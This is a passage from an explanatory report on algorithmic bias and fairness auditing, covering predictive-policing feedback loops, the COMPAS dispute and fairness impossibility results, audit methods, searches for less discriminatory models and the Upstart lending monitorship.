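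Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime is one of the few offences with an independent survey to compare against. Most of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The loop would arise even if the survey estimates were wrong, though this assumes that extra patrols lead to extra recorded crime.

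Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can make patrols far more unequal than crime rates. Their model is an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only police officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. Even when both districts have the same crime rate, the final mix depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final mix is equally likely. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols.

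In a simplified version without chance, the police make 1,000 patrols per round and divide them according to the crimes found in the previous round.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 42.9 | 62.8 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 29.8 | 77.2 |
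| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 |

The patrol split in round 2 is correct, because District B has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4%, and gets the same share of the patrols. But the crimes found in round 2 reflect both B's higher crime rate and its extra patrols, and the police attribute the whole difference between the districts to crime rates. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to A's by another 1.1.

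How fast patrols shift to B depends on how long the police keep their records. In the basic urn, they keep them forever. If each district began with 50 recorded crimes, B would get only 546 patrols in round 10, compared with 702 in the table. The proof that B eventually gets every patrol is therefore little help in predicting what a department would see in its first few years. Ensign and colleagues' simulation of PredPol falls between these cases because it used the latest 180 days of records.

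Their correction discards some of the crimes that patrols discover. It keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In round 10, it would keep 70% of the crimes found in A and 30% of those found in B, leaving 20.9 in A and 23.0 in B. B would then have 52.4% of the remaining crimes, so round 11 would return to the right allocation.

Crimes reported by residents also help, because they do not depend on where the police are. If residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, and reports count as much as discoveries, the formula in the same paper gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, which is close to correct even without discarding anything. But residents may not report crime equally. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, cite a simulation of Bogotá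 in which districts where victims reported less crime got too few predicted hotspots.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions to compare predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to recent hotspots. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm found the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average police share. When the simulation used all types of crime, the loop sometimes directed more police to white neighbourhoods. The researchers warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and might become worse in a longer run. On one measure, though, bias usually grew fastest under a hotspot method that used only the last month's records, as would be expected with so short a record.

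### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the best field evidence against the simulations. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, officers received a daily map with 20 small target areas. A random draw decided whether an algorithm or a police analyst made the map, and the officers did not know which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. In the Southwest division, officers arrested 1,887 Black people on analyst days and 1,818 on the same number of algorithm days.

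Inside the target areas, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better predictions, since reported crime was also higher there and arrests per crime did not rise. In the Southwest target areas, Black people accounted for 70% of the 102 arrests on analyst days and 76% of the 208 arrests on algorithm days. With so few arrests, that difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

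The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not immediately change who was arrested. It is weaker evidence about whether patrols distort the data used for later predictions. The algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, which mostly come to light when victims report them, so the extra arrests did not become training data. Days using the algorithm alternated with days using analysts in the same divisions, so if patrols had distorted the crime records, the distortion could have affected both the analysts' and the algorithm's later maps. The researchers would be pessimistic about a system that used arrests or offences that police have more discretion to pursue. Two of them were founders of PredPol.

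The Markup (2021) later examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties. The most heavily targeted areas had higher proportions of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdictions as a whole. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. A feedback loop can occur only if officers act on the predictions, and most departments would not release the data that could show whether they did.

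### People who learn from a biased system

People can also be part of the feedback loop. In the main experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 volunteers judged the sets of faces and called 53% of them sad, slightly too many. A model trained on their answers classified 65% as sad. New volunteers then judged more sets, and after each one they saw the model's answer and could change their own. They showed no bias at the start, when they called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the final block, they called 61% sad before seeing the model's answer.

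The bias did not grow when people took the model's place in the chain. When volunteers saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person, the bias grew, but less than when they knew the answers came from a model. Both the model's consistency and its reputation therefore seem to have mattered. The volunteers made quick judgements about faces and had no chance to find out who was right, so the size of the effect may not be the same in other kinds of work.

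*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an earlier experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, which found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions. It also cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse with a high-quality AI than with a poorer one, a problem its author called "falling asleep at the wheel".

But their own results, from 58,765 vacancies at Denmark's largest job portal, suggest the opposite. Recruiters there could look at an algorithm's list of candidates before searching for others, or ignore it. The algorithm's lists were less balanced by gender than the ones recruiters made alone. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves. Recruiters chose when to use the algorithm, often according to how hard a vacancy seemed, so differences between the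 jobs may explain part of the result. The portal also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender. These recruiters had to search and judge, which gave them more chances to correct a list than someone who only approves or rejects it would have.

### Models trained on the output of other models

Developers also train models on text, images or labels that other models have produced. Suppose someone used the 2017 cooking model to label a new collection of photographs, and it labeled 84% of the cooks as women. A second model trained on those labels could reproduce that figure exactly, and would then show no amplification compared with its own training data. An auditor would find the increase from 66% to 84% only by tracing where the labels came from.

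A text generator can preserve a disparity or enlarge it, depending on how it chooses words. If 66% of cooks in the data are women and the model writes "she" for a cook 66% of the time, its stories will on average keep that proportion, but if it always chooses the likelier word, every cook will be a woman. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in image generators when they kept trained models fixed and changed only the settings that control how the models produce pictures. Some settings increased the bias and others reduced it.

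Chance can remove small groups from the training data even when a model preserves proportions on average. If a group appears in 1% of a model's stories, a random sample of 100 stories will include nobody from that group about 37% of the time. A later model trained only on that sample could not learn about the group. Adding new human writing counters this, much as adding residents' reports makes the urn model of policing more stable.

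Models can also favour machine-written material even when they haven't been trained on it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had written to résumés written by people, even when the content was equally good. The measured bias was between 67% and 82% for major models of the time. This bias would create a disparity between groups if some protected groups had less access to the model an employer uses, or were less inclined to use it.

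### When an algorithm reduces a disparity

An algorithm can enlarge the disparity in its data and still treat people more equally than the human decision-makers it replaces. The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used the city's records to train a model to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, then simulated what would happen if it made the decisions. The model could reduce missed court dates without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without more missed dates, and it could do so while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

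The model had an advantage because it learned from what defendants did after release, not from the judges' decisions. But nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers inferred this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges. A simulation also leaves out how judges would respond to the model's advice.

The evidence that algorithmic lenders discriminate less is more mixed than its reputation suggests. An early version of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Bartlett and colleagues, reported that they discriminated less in mortgage pricing than lenders who met borrowers face to face. The version published in 2022 compared Black and Latino borrowers with others who posed the same credit risk to the lender. For mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, the gap in interest rates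 was about the same at online lenders as elsewhere. The gap was smaller at online lenders only for some federally insured loans. Even without a loan officer, a pricing formula can charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

An algorithm is most likely to narrow a disparity when the people it replaces judge similar cases inconsistently or with prejudice, when it learns from outcomes those people did not define, and when it has enough information about each person to avoid relying on group averages. It is more likely to widen the disparity when it has little information about each person, a single cut-off determines the decision, and new training data come only from cases the system selected.

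The last condition can change after a system goes into use. A bank's first model may learn from loans that hundreds of officers approved for different reasons, including loans to some people the model would reject. A few years later, the model has approved all the recent loans. If it wrongly rejects a group of borrowers, the bank gets no new repayment records from them to correct the error, unless it lends to some of them anyway or obtains records from another lender.

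## Which measure of fairness should an audit use, and why do the measures conflict?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether a defendant will re-offend, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that the tool's predictions were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Both had data to support their claims, and researchers trying to explain how that was possible produced the best-known mathematical results about algorithmic fairness.

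### Two readings of the same records

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters used a public records request to get two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as higher risk. They then searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years.

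| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| – of these, rated higher risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| – of these, rated low risk | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| – of these, new arrest | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica stressed the false positive rates of 45% and 23%. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk. Northpointe stressed the last row, where the rating was correct about equally often in both groups. Other researchers confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score had about the same re-arrest rate regardless of race. ProPublica replied that this was the perspective of the judges who used the product, and that defendants it had wrongly classified would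 see it differently.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had mistakenly kept too many re-offenders in the data, which raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the positive predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity they reported remains.

### Why both sides could be right

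Take a group of N people, of whom a share p would re-offend. This share is the group's base rate. If FNR is the false negative rate, the system correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. If PPV is the positive predictive value, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who would not re-offend gives the false positive rate:

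FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, as they did in the call-centre table. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
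|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would re-offend | 500 | 300 |
| – of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| – of these, wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| Would not re-offend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

A developer can choose which equality to give up. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 74% of that group's re-offenders instead of 40%. If both error rates were equal, 78% of flags would be correct in the first group and 60% in the second, so a flag would be stronger evidence of re-offending in the first group. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may sometimes be the best choice. In the Broward data, where the base rates were 51% and 39%, even a small difference in PPV would leave much more room to bring the error rates together.

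*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. It sets three conditions. The first is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the predicted trait. The second is that people with the trait have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without the trait do too. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

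The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people with the trait and y the average score of people without it. A group with base rate p then has an average score of px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this average to equal p. Writing the equation for two groups and subtracting one from the other gives:

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(x − y)

If the base rates differ, x − y must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the trait must score 1 and everyone without it 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge's own estimates.

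*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the dispute over fairness measures to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed incompatible definitions of a fair educational or employment test. The paper also proves that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. If the data for two groups differ in any way, a system that passes every test on the list will fail some other test. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the proof treats every difference between the groups as possible unfairness, including differences that harm nobody, but somebody still has to judge which differences matter.

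Most audits also don't need exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models satisfy several supposedly incompatible criteria if small gaps are allowed. How small the gaps can be depends on the base rates and the model's accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a formula for yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. The formula adds the miscalibration between groups to the gaps between groups in average score among people with the same outcome, weighting each by how many people it affects and how mixed the groups are. The total equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is spread between the groups.

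Halving the squared error therefore halves the total, so better predictions reduce the conflict. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness corrections to the COMPAS data, the corrections tended to reduce one kind of unfairness and increase another, and the loss of accuracy raised the total. However, the total is a net figure, so unfairness to one group can cancel out unfairness to the other.

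### Whom each measure protects

| Measure to equalise | What it protects | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Access to an opportunity | Hiring and admissions, especially if past ratings are unreliable |
| False positive rate | People who would suffer a penalty by mistake | Detention, fraud investigations |
| False negative rate | People whose need the system might miss | Medical screening, extra support |
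| Positive predictive value or calibration | The meaning of a flag or score | Scores that a judge, doctor or lender interprets |

The choice of measure depends mainly on what happens to the people the system flags. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives the maximum penalty to high-risk defendants and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not re-offend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If high-risk defendants were jailed for 12 months and everyone else were released, the COMPAS rates would mean that Black defendants who would not re-offend spent an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white ones. If a high score led to counselling instead, failing to flag someone who would re-offend would be the more serious mistake.

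Equal selection rates make little sense for a disease that is much rarer in one group, because they would mean testing too many healthy people or missing too many sick ones. Calibration matters whenever a person has to act on the score. If a judge knows that a score of 7 means a higher risk for one group than for another, the judge has a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently.

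In Broward County, COMPAS scores overstated women's risk of re-offending because they ignored sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 re-offended, compared with more than 60% of men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Equal treatment, in the sense that the same score corresponds to the same risk for both sexes, therefore requires using a protected characteristic.

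### The case against comparing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, even when the auditor measures them correctly. Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact risk and detains everyone above 50%. Group A has 100 defendants with a 60% risk and 100 with a 20% risk. Of the 120 who would not re-offend, the court detains 40, a false positive rate of 33%. Group B has 50 defendants with a 60% risk and 150 with a 20% risk. Of the 140 who would not re-offend, the court detains 20, a rate of 14%. The rates differ even though the court treats equally risky people identically.

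Whether a court holds two groups to the same standard depends on the cut-off, or margin, it applies to each. A false positive rate also includes people far from the cut-off, so it depends partly on how many high-risk and low-risk people each group contains. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Forcing false positive rates to match can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each Broward defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and assumed a cut-off of 25%, which amounts to detaining four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalising the false positive rates would require a cut-off of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 text assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but its argument holds only if they are switched.) The court would then detain white defendants with risks between about 17% and 25%, and release Black defendants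 with risks between 25% and about 31%, often into the communities where their likely victims live.

The false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. Making predictions for Black defendants steadily less accurate would eventually equalise the rates, but by then those predictions would be barely better than chance. Arresting many more Black residents for minor drug offences would also lower the Black false positive rate, because it would add low-risk defendants whom the court would release.

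Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. But this treats people equally only if the estimates are right. In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, part of the gap in arrest rates comes from policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, because these seem less affected by it than arrests for minor offences.

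Using one cut-off also doesn't protect applicants from a score based on too little information. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves imagine a bank that judges applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. Yet the bank can reject nearly all Black applicants, including many with good incomes and credit histories, because they live in areas with more defaults. Comparing error rates would show what share of creditworthy people the bank turns away in each group.

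There is also a moral reply. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people who would not re-offend "have done nothing to warrant" higher scores than their counterparts in another group. A mistake harms them whether or not the court used a single cut-off.

The objection is right that a gap in error rates does not prove a double standard and should not be eliminated regardless of the consequences. But the gap is still relevant. An auditor who finds one can check whether people just above and below the cut-off have the same risk in both groups, whether better information would separate them more accurately, and whether the recorded outcomes are reliable.

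### Equal scores on a biased target

A system can perform equally well for both groups on every fairness measure and still treat one of them much worse, if the outcome it predicts is a poor proxy for the one that matters.

A hospital might predict which patients will have high medical bills to decide who is offered extra care, as in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will have high bills. The system flags 100 people per group, and 80 of them turn out to have high bills, so the selection rate, both error rates and the positive predictive value are the same for both groups. But group A has 100 seriously ill patients and group B has 200, because half of group B's seriously ill patients get too little treatment to run up high bills. If the system flags none of those undertreated patients, it reaches 80% of the seriously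 ill people in group A and 40% in group B.

Correcting the training data can create the same false reassurance. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then indicated parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked against data from an audit study. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) want auditors to report who chose the system's objective, what alternatives they considered and why each proxy represents the real goal.

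### Disparities between combined groups

An audit can also miss a disparity by comparing the wrong groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a system that accepts every Black man and white woman but rejects every Black woman and white man. If the four groups are equal in size, the system accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so separate audits by race and by sex would find no disparity.

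Checking four combinations is easy, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a well-known learning problem for which no efficient method is likely to work in every case. Ordinary learning methods often do well on such problems, though, so an auditor can train a second model on the protected characteristics alone to search for a subgroup that the first model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues extended this approach by having one algorithm repeatedly search for disparities while another adjusts the model to reduce them. On a crime dataset with 18 protected characteristics, they obtained models that had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups and kept some predictive value.

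Real systems need such checks too. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common correction methods often achieve parity on single characteristics but leave substantial disparities between groups defined by a combination of characteristics. An audit can't require fairness for every possible group, because any imperfect system is unfair to the "group" made up of exactly the people it got wrong. The auditor therefore needs to decide beforehand which kinds of groups count. Small groups also produce false alarms, and Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size over a fixed rule such as four-fifths.

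### Do unequal selection rates show discrimination?

The legal dispute over disparate impact is partly about evidence. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another. In group A, 80 people apply for the first job and 20 for the second, so 52 succeed. In group B the numbers are reversed, and 28 succeed. The impact ratio is 0.54, well below the four-fifths threshold, although the employer selected both groups at the same rate for each job.

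Sceptics think that most real disparities are more like this example than like discrimination. Groups differ in age, education, experience and the jobs they seek, so even a fair employer should expect unequal results. Equal results do not prove fairness either. If group B's applicants are better qualified on average, equal selection rates may mean they face a higher standard. On this view, an auditor should compare people with similar qualifications and ignore the raw gap between groups.

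But adjusting for a difference can hide the discrimination that caused it. If the employer's recruiters steered group B towards the second job, comparing applicants job by job would hide the steering. Adjusting for performance ratings or arrest records can hide discrimination in the same way. An auditor can calculate selection rates without such records. An employer also knows why it rejected people, so it is reasonable to expect it to explain a large gap.

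In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not re-offend, the odds of a high-risk rating were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were 1.7 times as high. The adjusted figure is preferable if the record of previous offences is a fair measure of conduct, but it may be too low if that record partly reflects heavier policing.

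A gap in selection rates is therefore strong evidence of bias when the applicants are alike in everything relevant to the job, and weaker evidence when they differ for reasons the employer did not influence. An auditor can report the gap before and after adjusting for differences between applicants, and explain why each factor in the adjustment is a legitimate reason for treating people differently.

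### What to declare before testing

Because base rates differed so much between groups in Broward County, COMPAS was bound to fail some reasonable test of fairness. Auditors must choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they can often pick one that gives a convenient verdict.

For the call centre's hiring software, the auditor might declare that a flag means rejection and that the main concern is wrongly rejecting people who would have stayed. The false positive rate is then the main measure, and the auditor should state the largest acceptable gap between groups, say five percentage points, and who chose that limit. The auditor should also declare which groups and combinations of groups to compare, the cut-off in use, and the factors that may justify a gap, perhaps including relevant experience but not home address. Finally, the auditor should explain what "left within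 a year" is meant to measure, since harassment by supervisors can make people leave, and where the outcomes come from, since the call centre has none for people it rejected.

An audit that declares a main measure should still report the others. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that reporting only one can hide the trade-off that users most need to see. Its evaluations give gaps in both selection rates and error rates, with the impact ratio and the loss of accuracy where available. Publishing the underlying counts is better still. Because ProPublica released its data, other researchers could test Northpointe's defence, calculate different measures and find the reporters' mistake.

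## How do auditors look for bias while a system is being designed and trained?

Auditors check each stage of a system's life for the kinds of bias that can enter there, because applying their declared measure only once, at the end, cannot show where a disparity came from.

| Stage | Bias that can enter | Test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | The target is a poor proxy for what the decision should serve | Compare people with equal scores on an independent measure of the real goal | A stated purpose, and outcomes other than the target |
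| Data | Missing groups, prejudiced labels, inputs that stand in for group membership | Count groups, re-label a sample, compare with the population, predict group from the inputs | Training files, an account of who made the labels and how, each person's group |
| Training | The model serves the largest group best or enlarges a disparity | Train alternative models and compare them | Code, training data, computing time |
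| Testing | Good averages hide errors about small groups | Report errors by group and by combination of groups | Files the model has not seen, with reliable outcomes |
| Deployment | The cut-off or a new population changes who is affected | Compare live decisions with the test results, run paired tests | Decisions, cut-offs, cases where staff overruled the system |
| Monitoring | Feedback loops and gradual change | Repeat the measurements, investigate some people the system did not flag | Dated records of decisions and later outcomes |

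The first four rows come before release, when a developer can still change the target, the data or the model without having harmed anyone.

### Checking the target and the data

An auditor can test a target only by comparing it with something the model was not built to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared the illnesses of Black and white patients with equal scores. The call centre may have exit interviews that an auditor can use this way. If most of group B's early leavers mention the same two supervisors, "left within a year" partly measures how those supervisors behave.

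The auditor first counts how many people in the data belong to each group and combination of groups, and how many of them have each label. A set of 5,000 files may contain only a dozen women over 60 who left early. The auditor then compares the makeup of the data with that of the people the system will judge, who may differ from both past recruits and the general population.

Auditors check the labels separately. Reviewers who cannot see a person's group re-assess a random sample of old files, and the auditor compares their judgements with the recorded ones. If the reviewers agree with 90% of the low ratings that supervisors gave to group A but only 70% of those given to group B, the ratings of group B are less reliable. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that the labels are sound, because the reviewers may share the supervisors' prejudices or rely on notes that the supervisors wrote.

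If the inputs can predict each person's group, the auditor can check whether a particular input still predicts the target within each group. Home district fails this check in the call centre's files. Southern recruits left early more often overall, but within each group, recruits from the two districts left early at the same rate. If an input still predicted the target within each group, it would carry some information beyond group membership, and the case for removing it would be weaker.

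### Why equally accurate models differ

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build many equally accurate models, some of which have less disparate impact than others. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Here is an alternative to the call centre's first model, tested on the same 200 applicants:

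| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be stayers rejected | 6 in A, 12 in B | 7 in A, 9 in B |
| Would-be leavers invited | 6 in A, 12 in B | 5 in A, 15 in B |
| All mistakes | 36 | 36 |
| All invited | 80 in A, 60 in B | 78 in A, 66 in B |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Both models are right 82% of the time, but only the alternative passes the four-fifths test. However, 20 of the people invited under the alternative would leave, compared with 18 under the original. An employer that finds departures very expensive could therefore argue that the two models are not equally good.

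Such alternatives exist partly because training involves chance. The computer may start from random weights, go through the files in random order and learn from a random subset of them. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that repeating the same procedure can produce models with similar accuracy and materially different disparities. A search for a less discriminatory alternative makes use of this variation:

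1. Measure the existing model's accuracy and disparity, and decide how much accuracy the organisation could give up.
2. Train many candidates, varying the random starting point, the inputs or the settings that control training.
3. Discard the candidates that are not accurate enough.
4. Compare the disparities of the rest on files kept out of training.
5. Take the model with the smallest disparity, check that it does not treat another protected group worse, and test it again on fresh files.

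The final test is needed because the model that scores best out of 100 does so partly by luck. Even if all 100 had the same true disparity, one of them would look best on any given set of files.

Sceptics object that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer that a firm should weigh the expected gain against the cost. If training another model costs $100, and the firm values a reduction of one percentage point in the disparity at $10,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to gain less than 0.01 points. The firm cannot know the expected gain, so their method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that the gain is very unlikely to exceed. On public credit and housing data, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per new model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than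 10.

A firm could show this calculation to a court as evidence that its search was reasonable. But the calculation covers only one way of producing models, and a better alternative might use different inputs or a different target. The firm also chooses how much to value a smaller disparity, and a low value ends the search early.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes another worry, that multiplicity makes predictions look arbitrary. If two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, her rejection may depend on a random number. But the same is true when a developer keeps the first model it trains, and a search at least gives the developer a reason for choosing one model over another.

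### What the search costs an outsider

A developer can run this search overnight if the model is small. But a rejected applicant who sues under US employment discrimination law has to prove that an alternative exists, usually without the employer's data, computers or expertise. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a better model is possible without having to build it.

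The Pareto frontier is a curve showing the lowest error that any model of a given size can achieve at each level of disparity. If the employer's model lies on the curve, reducing the disparity would make its predictions less accurate. If it lies well above the curve, the employer could have reduced the disparity without making worse predictions. Tracing the curve normally requires training many models as large as the disputed one, which takes more computation than finding a single alternative.

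Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the curve changes with a model's size and the amount of training data. The outsider trains a few small models, perhaps only seven, fits the formula to their results and extrapolates to the large model in dispute. This requires test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the large model's size and how much data its developers used. Both sides should already have the test data by that point in a lawsuit, but the defendant has to provide the rest.

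The method would make a claim much cheaper, but it is not yet ready for use in court. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the formula covers only one measure of error and one measure of fairness, the difference in selection rates. An employer could also argue that a model that exists in theory may be hard to find in practice.

### Upstart and its monitor

The most detailed public record of such a search on a real product concerns Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks approve and price consumer loans. The model uses information about borrowers' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that this could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the groups agreed to appoint a law firm as independent monitor, with access to data and modelling techniques that outsiders rarely see.

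Upstart changed one input before testing began. It stopped grouping universities by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that universities where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the others.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a search for close proxies, which are inputs that are useful solely or largely because they reveal a protected characteristic. Some inputs were good predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or older, but their value to the lending model did not come mainly from revealing age. A lender can weaken the link between an input and age by capping the input, for instance by treating every credit account older than ten years as ten years old. Relman Colfax tested inputs one at a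 time, so it could not rule out that the model combined several of them into a proxy.

Black applicants' impact ratio for Upstart loan approvals was below 0.90, the threshold the monitor used in place of the less strict four-fifths. The monitor did not first adjust for creditworthiness, because a less discriminatory criterion may be able to replace even a legitimate one. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem "driven by decades of racial inequities". That may well be true, but Upstart might still have been able to use a model with a smaller gap.

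The monitor tried many combinations of inputs and settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, on which lower is better. The existing model's average score had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor was willing to accept an alternative up to 10 points worse. Two candidates stood out:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
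| Impact ratios | Improved for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the existing model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked the company to apply the same method to later versions.

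According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search for alternative models. It rejected the standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough, and the company and the monitor never agreed on another. Upstart said in its own statement that the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy.

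To illustrate the statistical disagreement, suppose the existing model has error scores of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five sets of test loans, and an alternative has scores of 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average score is within the existing model's normal range of variation. Upstart would reject it because it compares the two models on the same loans, and the alternative is five points worse on every set.

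Upstart is right that such a consistent difference is real, but the monitor replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. In one of the monitor's tests, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This may have made the alternative look better than it was, because the monitor had chosen which inputs to drop using data that included those later loans.

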